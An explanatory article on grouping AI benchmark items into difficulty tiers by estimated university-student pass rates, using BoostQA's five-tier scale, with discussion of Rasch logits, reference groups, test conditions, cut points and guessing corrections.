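# Sorting AI benchmark questions into difficulty tiers by how many university students would pass them

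## What a difficulty tier based on student pass rates is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers usually report the share of questions a model got right, but that number doesn't show which ones it missed. Some developers therefore also sort the questions into difficulty tiers and look at each tier separately. One way to sort them is by how many university students would get each question right. Each tier then contains questions with similar student pass rates, for instance all those that between 10% and 30% of students would pass.

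Those figures come from BoostQA, a project of Peking University and the Chinese internet company Meituan. For each question, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Diverse Synthesis for Mid-Training*, wanted the pass rate among students majoring in the relevant subject at universities in the top 100 of the QS world ranking, under standardized one-hour test conditions. They divided the possible pass rates into five tiers.

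| Level | Tier | Share of students who pass |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | basic | 80% or more |
| H2 | standard | 50% to just under 80% |
| H3 | improvement | 30% to just under 50% |
| H4 | challenge | 10% to just under 30% |
| H5 | extreme | under 10% |

A question that exactly 30% of students would pass goes into the "improvement" tier, the easier of the two tiers that meet at 30%. A sixth label, "other", is for entries that are not answerable questions.

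BoostQA is a training dataset, not a published exam benchmark. It contains about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) of machine-written questions and answers, for use midway through a model's training. Its developers used the difficulty scale to find where an existing model was weak, and then to shift the new questions toward the harder tiers. A language model estimated the pass rates from the text of the questions. The scale is still easy to analyze because its short definition specifies the students, the subject, the time limit and the boundaries between tiers.

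### The parts of the definition

An item is one question in a test or benchmark, with its answer key. The word comes from educational measurement, where it also covers exercises and practical tasks.

The pass rate of an item is the share of a stated group that answers it correctly. If $N$ students sit item $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 when student $j$ gets it right and 0 otherwise, then

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{ij}.$$

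Specialists in educational measurement call the proportion of test-takers who answer an item correctly its p-value or p+ (unrelated to the p-value of significance tests). Many people also call it the item's "difficulty", although a high value means an easy item. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) gives a mean difficulty of 0.99 for one set of recall questions, meaning the AI models almost never missed them.

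A cut point is the pass rate at which one tier of items ends and the next begins. BoostQA has four, at 10%, 30%, 50% and 80%. Ordinary testing uses a similar term, "cut score", for a point on a score scale where the treatment of scores changes. That definition comes from the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body. A cut score sorts people rather than items, for example into those who get a licence and those who don't.

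The reference group is the set of students whose pass rate defines the tiers. The definition also includes the test conditions, because time limits, an item's position in the test and how the test is run can all change how hard the item is. NCME calls this the item context effect.

A pass rate can depend heavily on the conditions under which students answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly picked 100 problems from *UGMathBench*, a set of 5,062 undergraduate mathematics problems from the online grading system of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and looked up how students had done on them. Each problem had results from between 99 and 1,537 students. Average accuracy was 56.5% on the first attempt and 96.1% on the final one. On BoostQA's cut points, the first average would put these problems in the standard tier, and the final average would put them well inside the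 basic tier. A pass rate therefore means little unless it is reported with its conditions, including the number of attempts allowed.

### Separating the item from the students: the Rasch model

A pass rate mixes two things together, how hard the item is and how good the students are. The simplest model that pulls them apart is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model. Each test-taker has one number, an ability $\theta$, and each item has one number, a difficulty $b$. The probability of a correct answer is

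$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

When a test-taker's ability equals an item's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. Livingston (2020) explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* that a probability of 0.70 means 70% of similar test-takers would get the item right.

Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b,$$

and the left-hand side is the logit of $p$, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A pass rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.39. A pass rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and 10% has a logit of −2.20.

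Suppose 30% of the reference group would pass an item and, for simplicity, that every student in the group has the same ability, set at 0. The logit of 30% is −0.85, so the item's difficulty is 0.85. For a group that is one logit stronger, the logit of the pass rate is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, which converts to a pass rate of 54%. The item moves from the improvement tier to the standard tier even though the item itself is unchanged. Abilities vary in real groups, so we have to average the formula over the students. This shifts the numbers somewhat, but items still move toward the easy tiers when the group is stronger.

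Logits also account for the fact that the same percentage-point change can represent different changes in difficulty. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41 logits, while going from 85% to 95% is a step of 1.21, about three times as large.

In the model, a student's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on a single ability and the item's difficulty. Livingston concedes that this is often untrue but says the model still works fairly well most of the time. Guessing is one reason it can fail. With four answer options, students who know nothing will still get 25% of the items right on average, which the formula above does not account for. Guessing also makes a four-option item unlikely to land in BoostQA's extreme tier unless one of the wrong options misleads most of the students.

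The test-takers in the formula don't have to be human. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted it to the results of AI models on 25 popular benchmarks. They preferred it to the plain failure rate because a strong model's failure is better evidence that an item is hard than a weak model's failure.

### Four quantities that share the name "difficulty"

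"Difficulty" in a benchmark's description may mean any of four different quantities, and readers often have to check the section on how the benchmark was built to find out which.

An expected student pass rate is a forecast. A person or a model reads the question and estimates what share of the students would get it right. BoostQA's labels are forecasts of this kind.

A measured student pass rate comes from students who sat the question, as with the 100 problems in *UGMathBench*. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) assembled pass rates for 79 programming problems from 11 university exams. It also counted the students who never attempted each problem, which a percentage alone does not show. Large exam programmes tend to publish the same kind of evidence in another form. The difficulty values in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) are official parameters for Brazil's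 national ENEM exam, which statisticians fitted to the answers of a very large number of students.

Course level is where in the curriculum an item belongs. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sorts its 57 problems into five levels, from "easy undergrad" to "research". A problem fits one of the four lower levels if it could plausibly appear in homework or an exam for students at that level, and no student has to answer it. Course level can therefore easily fail to match pass rate. For example, most undergraduates may fail a hard undergraduate problem, while most graduate students may pass a routine graduate one.

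Even the order of the tiers can be doubtful. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) sorts engineering questions into undergraduate, graduate and professional tiers. The models tested scored highest on the undergraduate questions, lower on the professional ones and lowest on the graduate ones. A likely reason is that the rubric for professional questions is mostly about realism (safety factors, constraints, practical checks), which need not make a question harder to answer.

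The fourth quantity is the share of AI models that succeed, the simplest form of what evaluation researchers can call machine difficulty. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about the regions of France, classes an item as easy if at least 80% of 32 models got it right, medium from 40% to 80%, and hard from 10% to 40%. Human reviewers rechecked the 190 items below 10%, which were treated as suspicious, and threw out 41, typically because sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. The same caution ought to apply to student tiers, because an item that almost nobody passes may have a bad answer key.

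Some collections mix difficulty labels based on human results with labels based on model results. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes Easy2Hard-Bench as having six subsets with standardized difficulty labels. The labels for three subsets (contest mathematics, competitive programming and chess puzzles) come from human results, and those for the other three come from a leaderboard of language models. A "hard" label therefore reflects human performance in the chess subset but model performance in the grade-school mathematics subset.

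A question's difficulty for students doesn't always closely track its difficulty for AI models, so treating the two as the same can mislead. *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024) collected 154 computer science exam questions from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, with difficulty labels from the lecturers and average student scores for 117 of the questions. Students did better on the questions that lecturers labeled easy, while the two strongest models in the study, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V, did better on those labeled hard.

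### What the tiers are for

The most common use of these tiers is to find where a model's accuracy drops. When Zhang and colleagues tested a partly trained Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, its accuracy fell steadily from 60.74% on H1 questions to 33.78% on H5 questions. They therefore synthesized more H4 and H5 material.

An overall score can hide this kind of pattern. Suppose two models both get 95% of the basic items right, but one gets 40% of the extreme items right and the other gets 20%. On a benchmark with nine basic items for every extreme one, they nearly tie, at 89.5% and 87.5%. With equal numbers of each, they score 67.5% and 57.5%. Sun and colleagues work out the general case, in which a benchmark score is an average over whatever mix of difficulties the benchmark contains. Of their 25 benchmarks, 10 departed substantially from an even spread of difficulties.

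They also prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the widest gap between items, the test can, in the worst case, miss the improvement entirely, however many times it is rerun. Tiers are a crude safeguard, since an empty or nearly empty tier is at least easy to notice.

A second use is to keep headroom, meaning room for stronger models to score higher. Exams written for people often have little headroom left. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), four models each answered the questions in two languages, and 48.3% of the questions were answered correctly in all eight runs and 6.5% in none. Because every run had the same result on these questions, 54.8% of the exam did not help distinguish the models. By contrast, *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes a set of 256 questions that students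 wrote for a course, half of which all four main models got wrong.

An extreme tier with plenty of questions should provide headroom if what is hard for people is also hard for models. That condition does not hold equally for all models. *PerfArena* (2026) breaks down the results of 13 models on programming problems by the easy, medium and hard labels of the practice site LeetCode. The weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, drops from 99% on easy problems to 73% on hard ones, so the problems labeled hard are harder for that model too. GPT-6 Astra drops only from 100% to 99%. LeetCode's hard problems offer almost no headroom for a model that strong, and adding more of them would not help.

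Tiers can also relate a model's score to human performance. The average student in BoostQA's reference group should score between 10% and 30% on a set of challenge items, because that is how the tier is defined. If the estimated pass rates are right, a model that scores 60% on the same items is ahead of that student. This is more informative than calling a model "human-level", which doesn't specify the humans or the questions.

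In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose going further by replacing any particular group of students with the world population. They build on ADeLe, a framework that rates the demands of each item. By its rule of thumb, 10% to 100% of all people would succeed on an item at level 0, 1% to 10% at level 1, and 0.1% to 1% at level 2, with the range falling tenfold at each level. A specialist item that half of BoostQA's elite students would pass might well be at level 2 or higher, because most people have never studied the subject. Romero and colleagues insist on a human reference because they consider a population of AI models "very volatile given the pace of progress in AI".

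## Choosing the students and the test conditions

A question's pass rate depends on the students and the test conditions, so a developer has to choose both before sorting questions into tiers.

In the Rasch model, a one-logit difference in ability between two cohorts can move an item by more than one tier. Suppose the students within each cohort are equally able, and 28% of one cohort pass an item, which puts it in BoostQA's challenge tier. The logit of 28% is −0.94, so for a cohort one logit abler it is 0.06, and about 51% of them pass. For that cohort the item is in the standard tier, two tiers from challenge, with "improvement" in between.

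Real cohorts contain both weak and strong students, which makes the jump smaller. If the abilities in each cohort follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one logit, about 47% of the second cohort pass an item that 28% of the first cohort pass, so the item moves only as far as the improvement tier. Researchers usually report gaps between student groups in standard deviations, which the same bell curve can roughly convert into pass rates.

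### Which students

Students at the same class of university can differ in ability from one country to another. *Computer Science Skills Across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (Loyalka et al., 2019) compared final-year computer science undergraduates in the four countries. American students outscored those in the other three by 0.76 to 0.88 standard deviations, and did about as well as students at elite institutions in those countries. Students at elite American institutions outscored their elite counterparts by about 0.85 standard deviations. On the bell-curve assumption, if 28% of the weaker elite group pass an item, about 44% of the stronger elite group would pass it, so two developers who both tested "students at elite universities" could put the same item in different tiers.

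A list such as BoostQA's top 100 spans several countries, so the pass rate also depends on how many students come from each. University rankings don't help much here. The World Bank's *Who Trains the Best Computer Scientists?*, a summary of the same research, says rankings don't capture what students learn.

The year of study is also easy to get wrong, because whether fourth-year students know more than second-year students can depend on the country. Loyalka, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Levels and Gains in University STEM Education*, followed tens of thousands of computer science and electrical engineering students and found that those in India and Russia gained academic skills in their first two years, while those in China did not. *University Education in China*, a brief on that research from Stanford's center on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), reports either no gains or marked declines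 in critical thinking and technical skills over the whole degree in China.

Students who have just finished a course presumably do better than those who took it two years ago, especially on questions that depend on recalling a formula or a definition. A developer who tests one group right after the course and another much later will mix up the effects of forgetting with differences in question difficulty.

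Even a student's major can be too coarse a description. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%, but one scored 94.1% on the questions from his own specialism. A pass rate among chemists therefore depends on how many of them work in the area of each question.

Which students are chosen within a department also matters. *PHYBench* (2025), a set of 500 physics problems, took its human baseline from 81 students at Peking University's School of Physics. Fifty of them had won gold medals in the Chinese Physics Olympiad, so the group was not typical of physics majors, even at a top university.

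### Under what conditions

Time limits and the way questions are presented can change how people compare with AI models. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about images under four conditions. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and read the question either before or after the image. Average human accuracy was 66.9% in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest, and the gap reached 24 points on one of the ten source benchmarks. Thirteen of the 20 AI models scored above the humans in the hardest condition, but only six did in the easiest. Exam time limits are much less severe than 80 milliseconds, so they probably have smaller effects, but they could still reverse a close comparison.

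A time limit is hard to interpret without knowing the number of items. The reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health study, has a two-minute limit for 13 items, or about nine seconds each. Many people will run out of time, so the pass rates of the last few items depend on whether the testers count unreached items as wrong.

The rules on books and tools need the same care, because allowing textbooks can change how questions rank by difficulty as well as their average difficulty. A question that tests whether students remember a constant is much easier with a textbook open, while one that takes a long derivation may be almost as hard as before. For *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level physics, some of the students worked without books and had 45 minutes per problem.

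Students also try harder when the result matters to them. The American testing organization ETS (2012) reported that changing only the instructions before a test significantly affected college students' scores. According to Memory Key's *The role of motivation on academic performance*, students who read that their own scores might go to faculty or employers scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the control group on the multiple-choice part. Under the bell-curve assumption, that gain would raise an item's pass rate from 28% to about 35% and move it out of the challenge tier.

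The effect isn't the same everywhere, so no single correction will work. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) offered incentives to students at two American and four Shanghai high schools. The American students improved substantially, but the Shanghai students didn't. If volunteers from several countries are pooled in a test with no consequences, differences in effort may be mistaken for differences in ability. The four-country comparison also calls for some caution, because its American scores came from ETS's existing data and the students may have had different reasons to try.

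Long questions will also look harder than they are for native speakers if half of the reference group reads them in a second language. For this reason, Wild, Kyröläinen and Kuperman (2022) kept only native speakers of the test language in their study of literacy and numeracy, *How representative are student convenience samples?* A benchmark developer could do the same, or report results for native and non-native speakers separately.

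### What counts as a pass

A pass rate requires marking each student's answer as a pass or a fail, but many university questions have several parts. *PHYSICS* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from doctoral qualifying exams, awards the fraction of parts that are correct, so three right answers out of five earn 0.6. If passing requires every part to be correct, an average score of 60% could mean any pass rate from 0% (every student gets three parts right) to 60% (60% of students get everything right and the rest get nothing). The students in *PHYBench* averaged 61.9% when only fully correct answers counted, and 70.4 out of 100 with partial credit.

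Strict marking also depends on a reliable grader. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a re-grading of the 100 *PHYBench* questions with public solutions. After the reviewers dropped 13 faulty questions and corrected the grading of the rest, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%. Most of the answers the original grader had repeatedly rejected were correct. If the same grader marked the students, their score of 61.9% is probably too low as well.

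The number of answer options affects human accuracy about as much as anything else a developer can change. Kang and colleagues cut questions down to two options each. When they restored the original options, up to five per question, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

How a developer combines the students' answers can also change the pass rate. In *PhysElite*, two or three students attempted each problem and the developers kept only the best score, which gave a human accuracy of 48.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that result would imply a single-student pass rate of 28% with two attempts per problem, or 20% with three. Some problems are easier than others, so the true single-student rate is probably higher than these estimates, but 48.5% is still not the share of students who would pass, which is what the tiers require. A majority vote can also raise the figure.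 In *ChemExplain*, the average chemist answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, but at least five of the eight chemists chose the correct answer on 94.0% of them.

### The human figures for MMLU and GPQA

Two of the best-known human baselines come from benchmarks that AI models have since outgrown, and neither gives what a tier would need.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free practice material online. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives two human scores for it. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, where guessing would get 25%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, because no group of experts took the test. For subjects based on real exams, such as the US medical licensing exam, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of a test-taker at the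 95th percentile (about 87% in the medical case). Where they had no such data, they made an "educated guess". The estimate describes someone near the top of each profession, so a typical graduate must score lower, and it can't be broken down into pass rates for single questions.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models were scoring above 90% on MMLU by January 2026. That is above the 89.8% estimate for humans, but the estimate is partly a guess, so it is hard to say which humans the models had outperformed.

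The developers of GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, tested the questions on people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the results. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognized their own mistakes or flaws. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely.

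The GPQA figures show how much the choice of major matters. On BoostQA's cut points, the average question would be "standard" for the experts and "improvement" for the others. The gap in knowledge is wider than the scores suggest, because guessing alone gives 25%. A group that knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 34%, and one that knew 53% would score 65%.

GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most AI developers report scores on, includes only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The reviewers' scores on it are perfect by construction, so a fair expert baseline requires new experts. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page from the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, gives 65% for experts in its introduction and 69.7% in its notes on the Diamond results. By September 2026 the top model had reached 95.45%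 on Diamond, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists the benchmark as archived because scores have saturated.

Human baselines in AI evaluations often have gaps in their design and reporting. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed such baselines in 2025 and published recommendations with a reporting checklist. According to a summary by Romero and colleagues, the review found samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models tested on different questions, and results reported without uncertainty. Kang and colleagues found similar problems in 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested.

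*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for reporting the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, the test conditions, the resources they could use and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers who sort questions into student tiers could use that list almost unchanged, adding the course, the year of study and the rule for partial credit.

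### Using the whole world as the reference group

Romero and colleagues use the world population as their reference, so they have to estimate how it would do on each item. They start with items that have known human success rates, taken from UK Biobank, two international school assessments (PISA for 15-year-olds and TIMSS for grades 4 and 8), a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, and ReliabilityBench, which has 401 questions.

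A language model is then given the item, its answer, a description of the people who took it and their success rate, and estimates what share of everyone alive would answer correctly under similar exam conditions. In one PISA item, for example, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% got it right. The model has to adjust that figure to account for the rest of the world's population, including people of other ages, people with less schooling and people who have forgotten their school mathematics.

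Nobody can check those answers directly, because the whole world has never been tested. Romero and colleagues instead tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave five models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. They also calculated the error from using the subgroup's rate unadjusted.

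| Test and measure | No adjustment | Best of five models | Worst of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR, mean error | 0.068 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| ICAR, correlation with true rates | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| TIMSS, mean error | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.164 |
| TIMSS, correlation with true rates | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

On ICAR the models were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points, clearly better than no adjustment. On TIMSS they were off by 12 to 16 points, enough to put many items in the wrong tier. Three of the five did worse than no adjustment, and the correlation fell for all of them. The comparison is slightly uneven because the unadjusted figures are averages over groups of students, while the models' figures pool all their predictions. The results still give little reason to trust the adjustment on tests that vary as much between countries as TIMSS does.

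Romero and colleagues examined the errors in the TIMSS predictions and found two clusters of countries. In the first, which includes the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In the second, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the predictions were practically useless. They attribute the difference to cultural distance from the models' training data and take it as a sign that the method fails predictably. Even if the failures are predictable, they are a problem for student tiers, because a reference group drawn from leading universities worldwide would include many students from countries like those in the second cluster.

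The models also give different estimates for the world population. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the actual test-takers' results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. The two models' estimates must therefore differ from each other by at least about 17 points on average, and there is no world sample to show which is more accurate.

Romero and colleagues use these estimates to adjust ADeLe's scales. Instead of a tenfold drop in the success rate at every level, they fit a separate base $B$ for each kind of demand, so that an item's level is

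$$L = -\log_B(p_{\text{world}}),$$

where $p_{\text{world}}$ is the estimated share of the world population that would get it right. The fitted base is about 32 for volume (how long the task takes), 17 for attention, 5.1 for knowledge, 1.7 for quantitative reasoning and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. An item that 5% of people would pass is at level 1.3 with a base of ten, but at level 1.8 on the new knowledge scale.

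Some of the fits are weak. For social cognition, items with higher ratings came out easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few examples at the upper levels.

They also acknowledge other limits. They had few sources of human data and tried only a few models and prompts. The models have Western biases, and very large countries could dominate the reference population. The world population also includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so an AI model could reach "human level" on this scale more easily than it could match healthy, educated adults.

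### A narrow group or a broad one

A broad reference group makes sense for skills that most people use. Wild and colleagues compared students with the general adult population in 32 countries and found a median literacy gap of 0.56 standard deviations. That puts the average student ahead of roughly 70% of adults, but the two groups overlap considerably. A reading test that is informative for students will usually be informative for everyone else too, and a sample that isn't made up of students makes a claim about "humans" easier to justify.

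Pass rates barely distinguish between university-level questions when almost everyone has to guess. Suppose one person in 1,000 knows the answer to a four-option physics question, one in 10,000 knows the answer to another, and everyone else guesses. The pass rates are 25.08% and 25.01%. Telling them apart reliably would take over three million test-takers for each question, and BoostQA's cut points would put both in the challenge tier along with nearly every other specialist question. Language models can estimate pass rates without test-takers, but Romero and colleagues validated their estimates on school and general reasoning questions, so their error rates may not apply to quantum mechanics.

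Among physics majors, the same two questions might have pass rates of 60% and 20%, a difference that a hundred students would be enough to detect. A narrow group is therefore the better basis for tiers of university questions, as long as the developer describes the students and conditions precisely enough for someone else to recruit a similar group. However, the tiers support claims only about that group. If a model beats third-year physics majors on challenge items, the developer would need a separate comparison to make claims about physicists or people in general.

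## Choosing the number of tiers and their cut points

Pass rates run continuously from 0% to 100%, and neither 50% nor 30% is a natural boundary between tiers. The OECD's *Proficiency Scale Construction* (2014), a technical chapter on the PISA school tests, describes the skills tested as having "no natural breaking points" and calls dividing them into PISA's levels "essentially arbitrary".

Cut points are therefore conventions, but some conventions have odd side effects. Converting BoostQA's cut points to logits shows two of them.

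| Tier | Pass rate | Range in logits | Width in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 80% or more | 1.39 and above | no limit |
| standard | 50% to 80% | 0 to 1.39 | 1.39 |
| improvement | 30% to 50% | −0.85 to 0 | 0.85 |
| challenge | 10% to 30% | −2.20 to −0.85 | 1.35 |
| extreme | under 10% | below −2.20 | no limit |

The improvement and challenge tiers both span 20 percentage points, but the challenge tier is about 1.6 times as wide in logits, so its items change labels less easily. Suppose the items in each tier are evenly spread in logits, and a stronger group of students makes every item half a logit easier. About 59% of the improvement items would then move to an easier tier, compared with 37% of the challenge items.

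The two outer tiers have no outer limit on the logit scale. An item that 9% of students pass and an item that 0.1% pass are both "extreme", although they are 4.6 logits apart, which is more than the 3.6 logits that the three middle tiers cover together.

A developer who wants equal steps could keep the cut points at 80% and 10% and move the inner two to about 55% and 27%, which makes each middle tier 1.19 logits wide. PISA's levels are narrower, at about 0.8 logits, and its top and bottom levels are open-ended too. Equally spaced cut points are harder to remember and explain.

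### How many tiers

More tiers preserve more of the information in the pass rates but leave fewer items in each tier. Suppose the pass rates are evenly spread from 0% to 100% and the developer cuts them into $k$ tiers of equal width. The tier labels then account for $1 - 1/k^2$ of the variance in the pass rates, which is 75% for two tiers, 89% for three, 96% for five and 99% for ten. Going from five tiers to ten adds three percentage points but halves the number of items per tier, from about 40 to about 20 in a 200-item benchmark. Tiers narrower than the typical error in the pass rates are also pointless, because many of the labels would then depend on chance.

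The content of the items can also suggest where to cut. The 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey tested American adults on everyday reading tasks and reported results on a scale from 0 to 500. Kolstad's *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention* describes how three researchers rated the tasks on features such as how abstract the requested information was and how tempting the wrong answers were. The tasks' demands seemed to shift upward roughly every 50 points, so the researchers put the boundaries at 225, 275, 325 and 375.

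Levels built this way indicate something about what the tasks require, which a cut point at a round percentage doesn't. A benchmark developer could try this by ordering the items by pass rate and looking for the point where they change from recall questions to long derivations. There may be no clear point, and even the literacy researchers rounded their boundaries to get equal intervals.

### Fixed cut points or equal-sized groups

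With fixed cut points, the number of items in each tier depends on which items the developer collected. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 232 competition programming problems into 36 easy, 79 medium and 117 hard.

Their cut points also show how much the choice of score matters. They scored each of the 73 problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest by multiplying the share of submissions that were correct by the share of teams that attempted the problem. Problems scoring 0.4 or more are easy, and those scoring 0.1 or less are hard. The score looks like a pass rate but is usually lower. Suppose 50 of 100 teams attempt a problem, they make 100 submissions in total, and 40 teams solve it. The pass rate is 40%, but the score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

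For the other 159 problems, which come from China's national informatics olympiad, Wang and colleagues used difficulty votes from contestants who had solved them. Nothing establishes that a vote of 6 out of 7 means the same difficulty as a score of 0.1, so the benchmark defines "hard" in two unrelated ways.

The alternative is to rank the items by pass rate and split them into groups of equal size, such as fifths. Every tier then has enough items, but the labels no longer show how hard the collection is. In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) counted a question as easy if at least two of three small AI models got it right. They applied this fixed rule to several sets of cybersecurity certification questions, and it removed 39.0% of the questions from one set and 67.4% from another. Splitting each set into an easier and a harder half would have hidden that difference. Zhang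 and colleagues also used fixed tiers to check their work on BoostQA. After they redesigned their question generator to aim for harder material, the share of its output in the two hardest tiers rose from 12.91% to 25.25%. With fifths, that share would have been 40% both times.

Equal-sized groups and fixed cut points also behave differently when a benchmark grows. Suppose 100 items are split into five groups of 20, and 50 new items are added that are all harder than the old ones. Each group now holds 30 items. The hardest group consists entirely of new items, and the 20 items previously in it are split between the second-hardest and middle groups. Those 20 items have new labels even though their pass rates haven't changed, and old and new scores on the "hardest" group are no longer comparable. With fixed cut points, the old items would keep their labels and the harder tiers would get bigger.

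Fixed cut points are better for any benchmark that will grow or that people will compare with others. If a tier has too few questions, the developer can write more for it. Equal-sized groups are fine for a single analysis of a set that won't change, provided the developer reports the pass rates that separate the groups.

### Guessing on multiple-choice items

On a multiple-choice item, some students pass without knowing the answer. In the simplest model, a share $k$ of the students know the answer and everyone else picks at random from the $c$ options. The pass rate is then

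$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{c},$$

and solving for $k$ gives the correction

$$k = \frac{p - 1/c}{1 - 1/c}.$$

At BoostQA's cut points, the correction makes a large difference for hard items and a small one for easy items.

| Observed pass rate | Know the answer, four options | Know the answer, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 78% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 30% | 7% | 22% |
| 10% | impossible (below chance) | 0% |

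At the 30% cut point between the challenge and improvement tiers, only about 7% of students know the answer to a four-option item, assuming the rest guess at random.

The pass rate on a four-option item can still fall below 10% if a wrong option misleads enough students. If nobody knows the answer, that option must mislead more than 60% of the students, with the rest guessing at random. Some good items do this, usually by exploiting a common misconception. But an "extreme" tier of four-option items would then consist of questions that mislead students, while an extreme tier of open-ended items would consist mostly of questions that few students know how to answer.

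The correction is rough, because students often know enough to rule out some of the options. If every student eliminates two of the four and guesses between the others, the pass rate is 50%. The formula then implies that 33% know the answer, when nobody does.

Guessing distorts tiers most when a benchmark puts multiple-choice and open-ended questions on the same scale. BoostQA uses one set of tiers for both four-option and essay questions. If 20% of students can answer a question, its pass rate as an open question is 20%, which puts it in the challenge tier. With four options, a quarter of the remaining students would guess correctly, raising the pass rate to 40% and moving the question to the improvement tier. The hardest tiers will therefore tend to contain mostly open questions, and a model's poor results there may be partly due to the format.

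One remedy is to sort every item by $k$ instead of $p$. Another is to give multiple-choice items their own cut points. For four options, the equivalents of 10%, 30%, 50% and 80% are 32.5%, 47.5%, 62.5% and 85%. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main American survey of school achievement, makes a similar adjustment. According to Kolstad, in 1995 it adopted a standard of 65% for open questions and 74% for multiple-choice ones. The formula for four options gives nearly the same multiple-choice standard, 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.7375.

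Very hard four-option questions are still difficult to tell apart with either remedy. With random guessing, a question that no students know has a pass rate of 25%, and one that 10% know has a pass rate of 32.5%, so a 10-point gap in knowledge becomes a 7.5-point gap in pass rates.

### How testing programmes place an item on a scale

Large testing programmes put people and items on one scale. Because the chance of success rises gradually with ability, they have to choose what chance a person must have of answering an item at the same point on the scale correctly. Specialists call this chance the response probability. The OECD chose 67% for its Survey of Adult Skills. In *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, a person who scores 300 has a 95% chance of success on an item at 250, a 67% chance on an item at 300 and a 28% chance on an item at 350.

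In the Rasch model, an item's location for a response probability $r$ is

$$b + \ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

A response probability of 50% puts an item at its difficulty $b$. The item sits 0.49 logits higher at 62%, 0.71 higher at 67%, and 1.39 higher at 80%. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I)* uses a 50% chance to define item difficulty in the statistical model, but often reports difficulty at 62% when describing proficiency levels.

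PISA's 62% comes from a requirement about students at the very bottom of a level. On a test with items spread evenly across that level, they should get at least half right. For a level $x$ logits wide, this requires

$$r \ge \frac{e^{x/2}}{1+e^{x/2}}.$$

With levels 0.8 logits wide, 60% would be enough, and 62% works for widths up to about 0.97 logits. At 62%, a student at the bottom of a PISA level gets about 52% of such a test right, and a student at the top about 70%. BoostQA's standard tier is 1.39 logits wide, so it would need 67% to meet the same requirement. A developer therefore can't set the width of the tiers independently of what "being at" a tier means.

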